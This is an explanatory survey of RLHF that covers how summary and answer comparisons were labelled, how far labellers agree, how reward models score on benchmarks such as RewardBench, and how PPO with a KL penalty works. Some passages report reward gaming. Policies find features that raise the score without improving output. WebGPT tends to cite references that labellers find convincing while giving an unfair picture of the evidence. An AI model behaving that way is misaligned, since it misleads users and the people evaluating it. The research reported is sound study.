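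Stiennon and colleagues adopted this plan and managed the labelling themselves. They first compared many summaries on their own and argued over their disagreements, then wrote instructions. They recruited labellers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by hurrying. New labellers went through paid training in which they sometimes saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labellers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. After that, the researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call.

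Before seeing the post, a labeller read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This step exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. The labeller then read the post and compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from certain that one was better to certain that the other was.

The researchers repeated the cycle and named the successive reward models rm1 to rm4. They trained each one on all the labels collected up to that point. The totals below come from adding up their list of sources.

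| Reward model | Comparisons | What the latest comparisons added |
|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 10,790 | Human-written summaries and an early supervised model |
| rm2 | 41,914 | Newer supervised models, and the best of 8 summaries as chosen by rm1 |
| rm3 | 47,145 | The best of 8 or 63 as chosen by rm2, and a policy trained against rm1 |
| rm4 | 64,709 | The best of up to 512 as chosen by versions of rm3, and three policies trained against rm3 |

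Labellers kept seeing summaries that the previous reward model had scored highly, and could mark down the bad ones. In the last round, nearly half of the 17,564 new comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained policy. But over the whole dataset, about 63% of the pairs contained only human-written summaries or outputs of supervised models. The dataset therefore has the fewest comparisons for heavily optimised summaries, where a reward model is most likely to go wrong.

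Labellers' standards can shift over a long project. As a check, most batches included some pairs comparing a supervised model's summary with the human-written one. The win rates stayed the same throughout, within noise.

### How much people agree

In the project's best-known agreement figures, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. It would be odd if labellers really matched the researchers better than the researchers matched each other, and with standard errors of 2 and 4 points, the gap could easily be chance. Both figures cover only pairs from one supervised model, for which the researchers had done the most labelling. For the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated labeller-researcher agreement at 73%.

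Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same trained policy. Agreement among researchers also fell to about 65% on these pairs, but it reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed with each other, so some of their disagreement evidently came from one of them missing something.

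Other disagreements are harder to resolve through discussion. In one post, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 worries that trying on wedding dresses will make her cry in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together. One summary covers both problems but wrongly says that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only the crying. Four labellers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The instructions listed accuracy and clarity among several qualities to consider, and stated that there were no hard rules for trading one against another.

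These rates are hard to compare with the 2019 ones because Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts. Two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. One rough correction is to divide the amount by which each rate exceeds chance by the maximum possible amount: (rate − chance) / (1 − chance).

| Data | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Distance from chance to perfect |
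|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Researchers with each other | 61% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Researchers with labellers | 38% | 17% |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Labellers with each other | 46% | 28% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researchers with labellers | 73% | 46% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Labellers with each other | 72% | 44% |
| WebGPT answers, 2021 | Researchers with labellers | 74% | 48% |
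| WebGPT answers, 2021 | Labellers with each other | 73% | 46% |

The 2019 rows follow the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and labellers, which would make the distance 28%, still well below the later figures. The datasets differ in how similar the outputs were, so small differences in the last column mean nothing, but the large one between 2019 and the later figures is informative. In 2019 the labellers agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as expected if they shared a standard of their own. By 2020, labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers had agreed with each other the year before.

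Training the labellers didn't fully remove the preference for copied text. On news articles, the new labellers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary. This time the researchers reviewed 143 of the judgments and generally agreed with them. In 20 cases labellers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of these 20, the written summary left out a key point, often because its author had assumed that readers could see the headline, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. On Reddit posts, however, copying now did poorly. So the 2019 result probably arose because the news summaries were worse than assumed and because labellers took a shortcut on the Reddit posts.

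Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding doubtful labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels improved its accuracy less than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the labellers who agreed least with others didn't help either. Taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the cost per pair, so the team usually paid for one label on each of three pairs instead.

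### Making an answer checkable

A labeller can read a Reddit post in a minute and see whether a summary is faithful to it. A paragraph explaining a point of science or history is harder to check, because a false statement may look just like a true one. Nakano and colleagues therefore had WebGPT quote passages from the web pages it visited and cite them in its answer. They asked labellers to judge only whether a claim was supported, either by a reliable reference or by common knowledge, and not to research whether it was true.

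The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or shouldn't be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well it is supported and how relevant it is.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they say at each level of support, and on coherence.
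7. Weigh everything up and say which answer is more useful overall.

The average WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes. At that rate, the project's 21,500 comparisons would have taken about 3,600 hours, while contractors in 2017 compared 5,500 pairs of game clips in about five hours. For most of the project, labellers had to complete every step for only a tenth of the pairs and could go straight to the final verdict on the rest. Training used only that verdict, and treated "much better" the same as "better". The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the labellers' other answers, but this hardly improved its accuracy. The earlier steps were useful because they made labellers read carefully before choosing.

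Judging whether a source supports a claim is easier than judging whether the claim is true. It is also easier to write unambiguous rules for judging support, so labellers agree more often. But a claim can have a citation and still be false. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and began its answer by affirming that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues attributed this to the question, which came from a test designed to catch common misconceptions and was unlike those used in training.

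They were more worried that training on these labels rewards a policy for finding references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references give an unfair picture of the evidence. An answer that quotes the three studies in favour of a treatment and omits the ten against it could pass every step above, because the labeller sees only the references that the model chose. The researchers saw early signs of this problem in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever assumptions a question contained, and they expected it to get worse with more capable models. One remedy they proposed was to train models to find evidence both for and against a claim.

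References don't help a labeller when the source is too long to read. Jeff Wu and colleagues dealt with this in *Recursively summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) by splitting each book into short sections. The model summarised the sections and then summarised those summaries, so a labeller could judge one step without reading the whole book. Ouyang and colleagues later cited the paper as an early example of the difficulty people would have in directly evaluating the work of superhuman AI systems.

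### Whose preferences these are

InstructGPT's prompts covered almost anything a customer might type, including sensitive subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues chose their labellers with a screening test. Candidates flagged toxic, sexual, political and other sensitive text, ranked responses, and wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and chose about 40 people. For each prompt, a labeller rated every response from 1 to 7 and marked problems such as invented facts or harmful advice, then ranked the responses.

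These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same companies, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening evidently wasn't needed to get people to agree. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 at similar rates, which suggests that the model had learned more than the tastes of the 40 labellers who produced its training data. But the two groups were recruited in the same way, so this is only weak evidence of how other people would have chosen.

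Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to several sets of preferences at once, starting with those of the labellers, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and nearly three-quarters were under 35. WebGPT had 56 contractors, but five provided about half of the demonstrations and comparisons.

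The researchers' own preferences influenced the comparisons through the instructions and their answers to labellers' questions. For example, they had told labellers to reward responses that admit uncertainty, and suspected that this was one reason why InstructGPT hedged so much. Its response to a question about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers also set the labellers' priorities. The reward model was trained on labels that put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but the researchers reversed this order for the final evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they cared about most.

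Customers had an influence too, since they wrote most of the prompts. They came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased it towards the company's own circle. The labellers never spoke to the customers, so they had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted, without knowing where the response would be used. A customer's wishes can also conflict with those of the people who use its product, as when a company wants a chatbot that keeps users on its site for as long as possible.

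Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone. They suggested building models that adapt to the preferences of different groups, or giving some labellers' views more weight, such as those of a minority group when a text mainly affects its members. Either approach would require knowing who disagrees with whom, and about what. To save money, they had only one labeller judge most comparisons, so their data can't show which prompts labellers disagreed about.

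The format of the data also mattered. Rankings of more than two responses can reveal groups of people with different preferences, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. InstructGPT's labellers produced such rankings, but the training procedure split them into pairs.

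## How well reward models predict people

Researchers test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training. The model scores both outputs, and its prediction is correct if the output the labeller chose gets the higher score. The share of correct predictions is the model's held-out accuracy. Guessing gets 50%, but 100% can't be expected because two labellers who see the same pair often choose differently. Researchers therefore compare the model's accuracy with how often labellers agree.

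A model's accuracy can exceed that agreement rate. Suppose 80% of labellers would choose B on every pair. Two labellers picked at random would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts B would match a random labeller 80% of the time, because it never makes the minority choice. If labellers are instead unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them still agree 68% of the time, but no model can beat 68%. With an agreement rate of 68%, the best possible accuracy is therefore between 68% and 80%.

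Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on four sets of summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model at the same settings, so the reward model couldn't do well just by recognising the better summariser. The table shows how often each predictor matched a labeller's choice, with standard errors for the first two columns.

| Source of both summaries | Another labeller | 6.7-billion reward model | 1.3-billion reward model | Always picking the longer | ROUGE |
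|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervised model, Reddit | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 65.8% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Large supervised model, Reddit | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 67.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Policy trained on the large reward model's scores, Reddit | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 57.4% | 55.8% | 49.9% |
| Supervised model for news articles | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 66.5% ± 1.3 | 64.8% | 62.4% | 55.2% |

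On the small supervised model's summaries, the large reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did. The majority choice of a panel of at least three labellers predicted it better, matching a further labeller 74.4% of the time. The reward model also matched the researchers' own choices about as often as a single labeller did (78.0% and 77.7%), while a panel matched them 84.4% of the time.

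The reward models had trained only on Reddit posts, so the news result is a test on unfamiliar material. The large model again came close to the labellers' agreement with each other. But always picking the longer summary gets 62.4% on news, only four points less. Labellers may have had good reason to prefer longer news summaries, which can cover more of the article, and a reward model with a general liking for length would share some of their choices. (The paper's main text also gives 62.4% as the small reward model's accuracy on news. The appendix, which the table follows, gives 64.8%, so the main text may have picked up the figure for length by mistake.)

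### Small changes to a summary

An accuracy figure doesn't show which features of a summary affect the score, so Stiennon and colleagues built pairs in which one version was clearly meant to be better. In some pairs, one summary swapped people's roles, so that whoever did something in the post had it done to them instead. The large reward model scored the original summary higher 97.4% of the time. It scored a post's real title above a random one 98.5% of the time, and three sentences in their original order above the same sentences shuffled about 76% of the time.

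The larger reward model penalized repetition only weakly. It scored a post's title higher when printed once than when printed twice in 58.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. But on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, the smaller model scored summaries higher with "What should I do?" added to the end about two times in three, probably because many of the other training posts do ask for advice. The larger model scored the summaries with the added question higher only a quarter of the time.

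In the test for length bias, labellers edited summaries to improve them, and other labellers compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made the summary longer, the large reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, the figures were 66.0% for the reward model and 76.2% for people. These figures come from the appendix and differ slightly from those in the main text. People also liked the shortening edits less, so some of those edits may have been less successful. The evidence of a length bias is therefore the ten-point gap between the model and people on shortening edits, rather than the model's full drop of 23 points.

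Some errors involved a single word. One summary described a friend who smashed the writer's phone on seeing a picture of a tarantula, and ended by saying that the writer had lost a good friend. An editor changed that last "friend" to "phone", and the score fell by 0.64. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicted that only 35% of labellers would prefer the correction. The paper printed six other examples of small edits with large effects, and the score moved in the right direction in all of them.

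### More data, larger models and new labellers

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues found a larger gain from doubling the comparisons (about 1.8 points) than from doubling the model's size (about 0.4), though they described the trend with size as noisier.

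At these rates, going from the smallest summary model to the largest raises accuracy by about 11 points. WebGPT's reward models covered a wider range, from 760 million to 175 billion parameters, but going from the smallest to the largest adds only about 3 points. One possible reason is that the smallest summary models were still poor at reading comprehension, while even WebGPT's smallest model was large enough for this to matter less. WebGPT also had only about a quarter as many comparisons to train on, so a lack of data may have limited accuracy more than model size did. Neither paper tested these explanations, and the tasks differ too much to judge them from these numbers.

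If the trends continued, gaining five points of accuracy from more data alone would take about seven times as many comparisons for WebGPT and 23 times as many for summaries. The existing summary comparisons had already taken thousands of hours of labellers' time. The initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data also affected the result, so Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model from 3 to 10 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

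These tests mostly used new comparisons from labellers whose choices were also in the training data. The InstructGPT paper tested whether reward models had learned the tastes of particular people. It split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this with each group left out in turn. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers in the training groups and 69.6% on the others, so most of what the models learned carried over to new people. But all the labellers had passed the same screening test, so the gap might be much larger for people outside the project.

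### Two summaries from the same policy

When a reward model selects the best of several answers, or guides a policy during training, it compares outputs from one policy. It doesn't need to rank fluent summaries above garbled ones if the policy no longer writes garbled ones. The most relevant figure in the first table is therefore 62.3%, for summaries from the policy trained on the reward model's own scores. The figure for the large supervised model's summaries was 69.7%.

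This fall in accuracy has two possible causes. The pairs may be harder to judge, because training pushes a policy towards outputs that score well, and two of its summaries are then often about equally good. A reward model can score such pairs correctly and still have low accuracy. If every pair had a true reward gap of 0.5, for example, under the Bradley-Terry formula only 62% of labellers would choose the better summary. Alternatively, the reward model may be worse at judging these summaries, because they are unlike those in its training data or because the policy has found features that raise the score without improving the summary.

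Harder pairs should make people disagree with each other more, whereas a worse reward model alone should not affect how often they agree. Labellers' agreement with each other fell from 70.8% to 60.4%, a larger drop than the reward model's, and the researchers' agreement was also lowest on pairs of this type. Both results suggest that most of the reward model's drop came from harder pairs.

The labellers' figure is weak evidence on its own, though. Its standard error is 5.9 points, about what 70 judgments would give, and a true agreement rate of 70% would be less than two standard errors away. If that were the true rate, the reward model would have fallen several points behind people. This policy was also only moderately optimised, with a KL divergence of 14 nats from the supervised model, and the reward model's training data included thousands of pairs from similar earlier policies. Under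 much heavier optimisation, the scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Weaker scorers did worse on the trained policy's summaries. The small reward model predicted people's preferences 57.4% of the time, less than two points better than always picking the longer summary. ROUGE did no better than chance, and the probability that the supervised model gave each summary did slightly worse than chance. A measure that seems useful on a mediocre model's outputs can fail once the outputs improve.

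Accuracy on random pairs also doesn't show how well a reward model judges the top-scoring answers in a large batch. When it is used to pick the best of 64 answers, the chosen answer may have scored highest because it is unusually good or because the reward model overrated it.

### Public benchmarks

Each of the early teams tested its reward model on its own labels, so nobody could compare one team's model with another's. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public test covering chat, reasoning and safety, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. It uses pairs with a clear answer, such as working code against code with a bug, so disagreement between people no longer lowers the scores. Scores on it soon passed 90%, but this doesn't mean that reward models had become far better at predicting people than in 2020, when they scored 70%.

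Some of the high scores also came from overlap between training data and the benchmark. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that 4,957 pairs in a widely used set of training comparisons from the AI company Skywork overlapped with RewardBench's prompts, and that Skywork removed those pairs in a later version.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased and taken from real chatbot conversations. For most prompts, the scorer must rate the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. Five sets of prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and obeying exact instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. A sixth, smaller set has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.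 Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on RewardBench. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model, for instance, had a reported score of 95.0 on RewardBench and got 76.5 on the new test. The table shows some of the 2025 results, with LLM judges marked.

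| Scorer | Average | Factual accuracy | Exact instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8 billion) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5, 72 billion), judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1, 70 billion) | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 |

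The leading model is small and trained only to score, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was well ahead in mathematics, where it helps to be able to solve the problem. Similarly, when Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, those built on Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics, beat much larger ones built on Llama in that subject, whatever comparisons they trained on. Although the InstructGPT researchers had seen overfitting after one pass through the data, Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helped, and eight of their 18 best models had trained for two.

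Another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests for a preference for polish, the modern equivalent of the length bias. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, its builders plant errors in some responses and restyle others to look more polished, so a scorer does well only if it puts substance before style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores at three levels of difficulty, and on the hard level the style favours the wrong response. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model got 88.9% on the easy level and 42.1% on the hard one, worse than guessing. The leading version of Skywork-Reward-V2 got 97.6% and 93.5%, so reward models can avoid this preference, at least on this type of test. But most of the smaller V2 models still scored between 55% and 70% on the hard level.

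The benchmarks of 2026 test more specialised judgments, and a good general score doesn't guarantee a good result on them. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested whether scorers can judge how well a piece of writing meets detailed requirements. On the hardest of its three measures, people scored 79.4, but the Skywork model that leads the RewardBench 2 table scored 32.9. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored 78.7. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task scored 78.0, so the problem seems to be what the general reward models learned to detect rather than their size.

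Other new tests cover long documents and individual users' tastes, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers research reports. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well scorers judge whether an AI agent operating a computer completed its task. All 27 of its reference scorers were prompted language models. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, and GPT-5.5 was second. No single scorer is best across all these tests. The older tests remain in use. *RM-OPD* (October 2026) evaluated its models on eight public benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench.

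### Accuracy and usefulness in training

Developers want a high benchmark score because they expect it to lead to a better policy, and for best-of-n selection it generally does. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

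The link between RewardBench 2 scores and policy quality was much weaker for PPO training. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models and measured the results on nine tests. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 gave policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had usually started from a different language model than the policy, or been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The researchers advised developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model rather than download the top model itself.

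*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives part of the explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them. Suppose one reward model gives Summary B of the dating post 1.3 and the other summary 0.4, while a second reward model gives them 0.41 and 0.40. Both rank Summary B first, so they have the same accuracy on this pair. But a policy shifts probability towards an output according to how far that output's reward exceeds the average, so the second reward model would barely push the policy towards B.

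The important quantity is reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn from the policy. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so the researchers first put all their reward models on the same scale. On that scale, low variance means the reward model uses most of its range on outputs the policy hardly ever writes. For example, it might score prose far above gibberish but give nearly the same score to every sensible summary.

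Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The result holds for both the true reward and the learned one, however accurate the reward model is. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy can be nearly useless for another.

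The test used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward, so accuracy could be measured exactly. New reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and those of other models. Another scorer, made by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order, had perfect accuracy and low variance.

| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
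|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the learned reward models even worked better than the true reward, as learned rewards had for some of the simulated robots in 2017. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. The second correlation was negative partly because of the squeezed scorer, which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow, and they noted that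 other sets of reward models can give a different relationship. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

Accuracy matters more the longer training goes on. With a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. This tended to happen with reward models that were accurate on other models' outputs but inaccurate on the policy's own, and these reward models also trained the policy poorly. A public benchmark can't detect the problem because its responses come from other models. High variance doesn't help if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own scores but not in the true reward. For best-of-n, by contrast, Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly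 accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Other studies have found that accuracy is a poor guide to training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy on three benchmarks and the quality of the trained policies. On one of those benchmarks, all the models scored between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that any correlation would be hard to see. A stricter score that also considers whether the reasoning is sound had correlations above 0.92 with policy quality. *RRC* (2026) trained a reasoning reward model and an ordinary one on the same comparisons. The reasoning model was much better at ranking responses, but most of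 its advantage disappeared when its verdicts were used as scores in reinforcement learning.

A benchmark could also give more weight to the errors that do the most damage. Ordinary accuracy treats all wrong rankings alike, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some are harmless to a policy in training and a few help it. Its weighted versions of accuracy usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models capture individual users' preferences, predicted the order of reward models after PPO better than two rival tests did, but its rank correlation was only 0.37.

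## Training a language model against the score

Four of the five papers trained a language model with PPO. In each round of PPO, the language model generates a new batch of outputs. The algorithm then updates the model on that batch and discards it. InstructGPT trained for 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, or 500 rounds.

### One update

In the dating post example, the policy writes a summary one token at a time, picking each token at random according to its probabilities. Suppose the summary is 40 tokens long and the reward model gives it a score of 2.0. The reward model scores only finished summaries, so the first 39 tokens have no scores of their own.

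The next step subtracts the KL penalty. Write π for the current policy and ρ for the supervised model. PPO trains the policy on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score and β sets the price of moving away from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05. If the log ratio for this summary is 10, the reward is 2.0 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. Another summary with a score of 1.8 and a log ratio of 2 would earn 1.7, so training would favour it even though the reward model scored it lower.

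The log ratio of a text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty to each token. In the example, the average token has a log ratio of 0.25 and a penalty of 0.0125. The score of 2.0 is added at the last token.

A reward of 1.5 may be good for a difficult post and poor for an easy one. PPO therefore uses a value network, which takes the post and the summary so far as input and predicts the reward still to come. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted one. If the prediction before the first token was 1.1 and the summary received 1.5, the advantage is 0.4.

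PPO assigns credit to each token based on how the prediction changes when that token is added. If the prediction rises from 1.1 to 1.3 when the policy writes "first" before "date", "first" is credited with 0.2, minus its penalty. Later changes also count towards the word's advantage. In Stiennon and colleagues' settings, the weight of a change shrinks by 5% with each token, so a change 14 tokens later counts about half as much.

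Finally, PPO adjusts the policy. For each token, let q be its probability under the adjusted policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage. PPO raises the average of

min(q × A, clip(q, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any q below 0.8 with 0.8 and any q above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 30%. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards raising that probability to 36% but no further. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rewarding reductions at 24%. The advantages come from text that the earlier policy wrote, and they become less reliable as the policy changes. The 2019 and 2020 papers went over each batch four times before discarding it, and InstructGPT's training went over it once.

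The clip limits how far the policy can move from its state at the start of each round, but small changes over many rounds can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty limits this total change because it is always measured against the supervised model.

### What the penalty is for

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

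The first reason follows from splitting the logarithm into two terms. On average, −β log π is β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, so the penalty rewards the policy for keeping several ways of summarising a post instead of settling on one. The other term, β log ρ, rewards it for writing text to which the supervised model assigns high probability.

In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. When they trained a policy on a sentiment classifier's scores without the penalty, one continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

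A small change in β can greatly change how far the policy moves. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies against the same reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and the policies ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the supervised model, respectively. Their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy moved 14 nats, so at a β of 0.05 the penalty reduced its reward by an average of 0.7.

Two runs with the same β can also end at different distances, which makes them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target distance and let β vary. After each batch, they measured the KL divergence and adjusted β by at most 2%, raising it if the divergence was above the target and lowering it if the divergence was below. The targets were 10 nats for happy text and 6 for vivid description.

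### The value network

In the 2019 experiments, the policy and the value function shared one network. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network, because its updates early in training could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. In a direct comparison, the policy reached a higher reward with a separate value network, but the two networks used more memory.

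A separate value network can also start from the reward model's weights. The reward model already estimates how good a finished summary is, so the value network only has to learn to make that estimate from a partial summary and to account for the penalty. InstructGPT also started its value network from a reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried combining the reward model and the policy in a single network, hoping that the reward model would improve along with the policy and become harder to exploit. They couldn't make it work because they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but two million episodes for the policy, and repeating the labels often enough to keep up with the policy's training caused overfitting.

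### GPT-2 in 2019

In Ziegler and colleagues' controlled test, a reward model learned from the sentiment classifier's choices. It needed 20,000 to 60,000 of them before training a language model against it raised the true reward almost as much as training directly on the classifier's scores.

For the style tasks, 5,000 human comparisons were enough. Labellers preferred the trained policy's continuations to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the happy-text task and 86% in the vivid-description task. Policies trained on 20,000 comparisons did no better. In the happy-text task, labellers also preferred the policy trained on human comparisons to one trained on the classifier's scores 77% of the time. The classifier had been trained on product reviews, which are probably a poor guide to whether fiction is cheerful.

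Labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to the supervised model's for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. The trained policy had started from the pretrained GPT-2, without learning from any example summaries, and it mostly copied sentences from the text. It was selective about what it copied, because its summaries began with the article's first three words for 78% of news articles but for only 1% of those that opened with a label such as "Winner:".

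When the same training started from the supervised model, the resulting policy copied only 6% of its sentences from Reddit posts and 30% from news articles. It had the best ROUGE scores of all the trained models, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate, and labellers preferred the copying policy on 80% of posts and 74% of articles. PPO can only reinforce text that the policy produces. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied, and Ziegler and colleagues suggested that the copied summaries were accurate and so earned higher rewards.

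The reward formula also helps explain why the overnight run with the sign bug produced fluent text. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that a reversed reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text. Reversing the sign of all of R would have rewarded the policy for moving away from its starting model. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals presumably cancelled out for the penalty, so it kept the text fluent while training pushed the policy toward the lowest scores.

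### Summaries in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues started all their policies from supervised models and measured how often labellers preferred a policy's summary to the one the original poster had written. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win 50%, so labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human-written ones it had first learned from.

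The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better still, but it also wrote longer summaries than the posters did. To control for length, the researchers fitted a model that predicted labellers' choices from which policy wrote each summary and how long it was. With the lengths set equal, the win rate fell by about five points, to about 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of the policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

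Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The large policy got a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the posters' own summaries. The policy improved on every measure, most of all on coverage of the important points.

The policies were trained only on Reddit, but they could also summarise news articles. The large policy averaged 5.25 out of 7, against 4.41 for the supervised model trained on Reddit and 5.40 for a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries. Its summaries were a little over half as long as the news model's.

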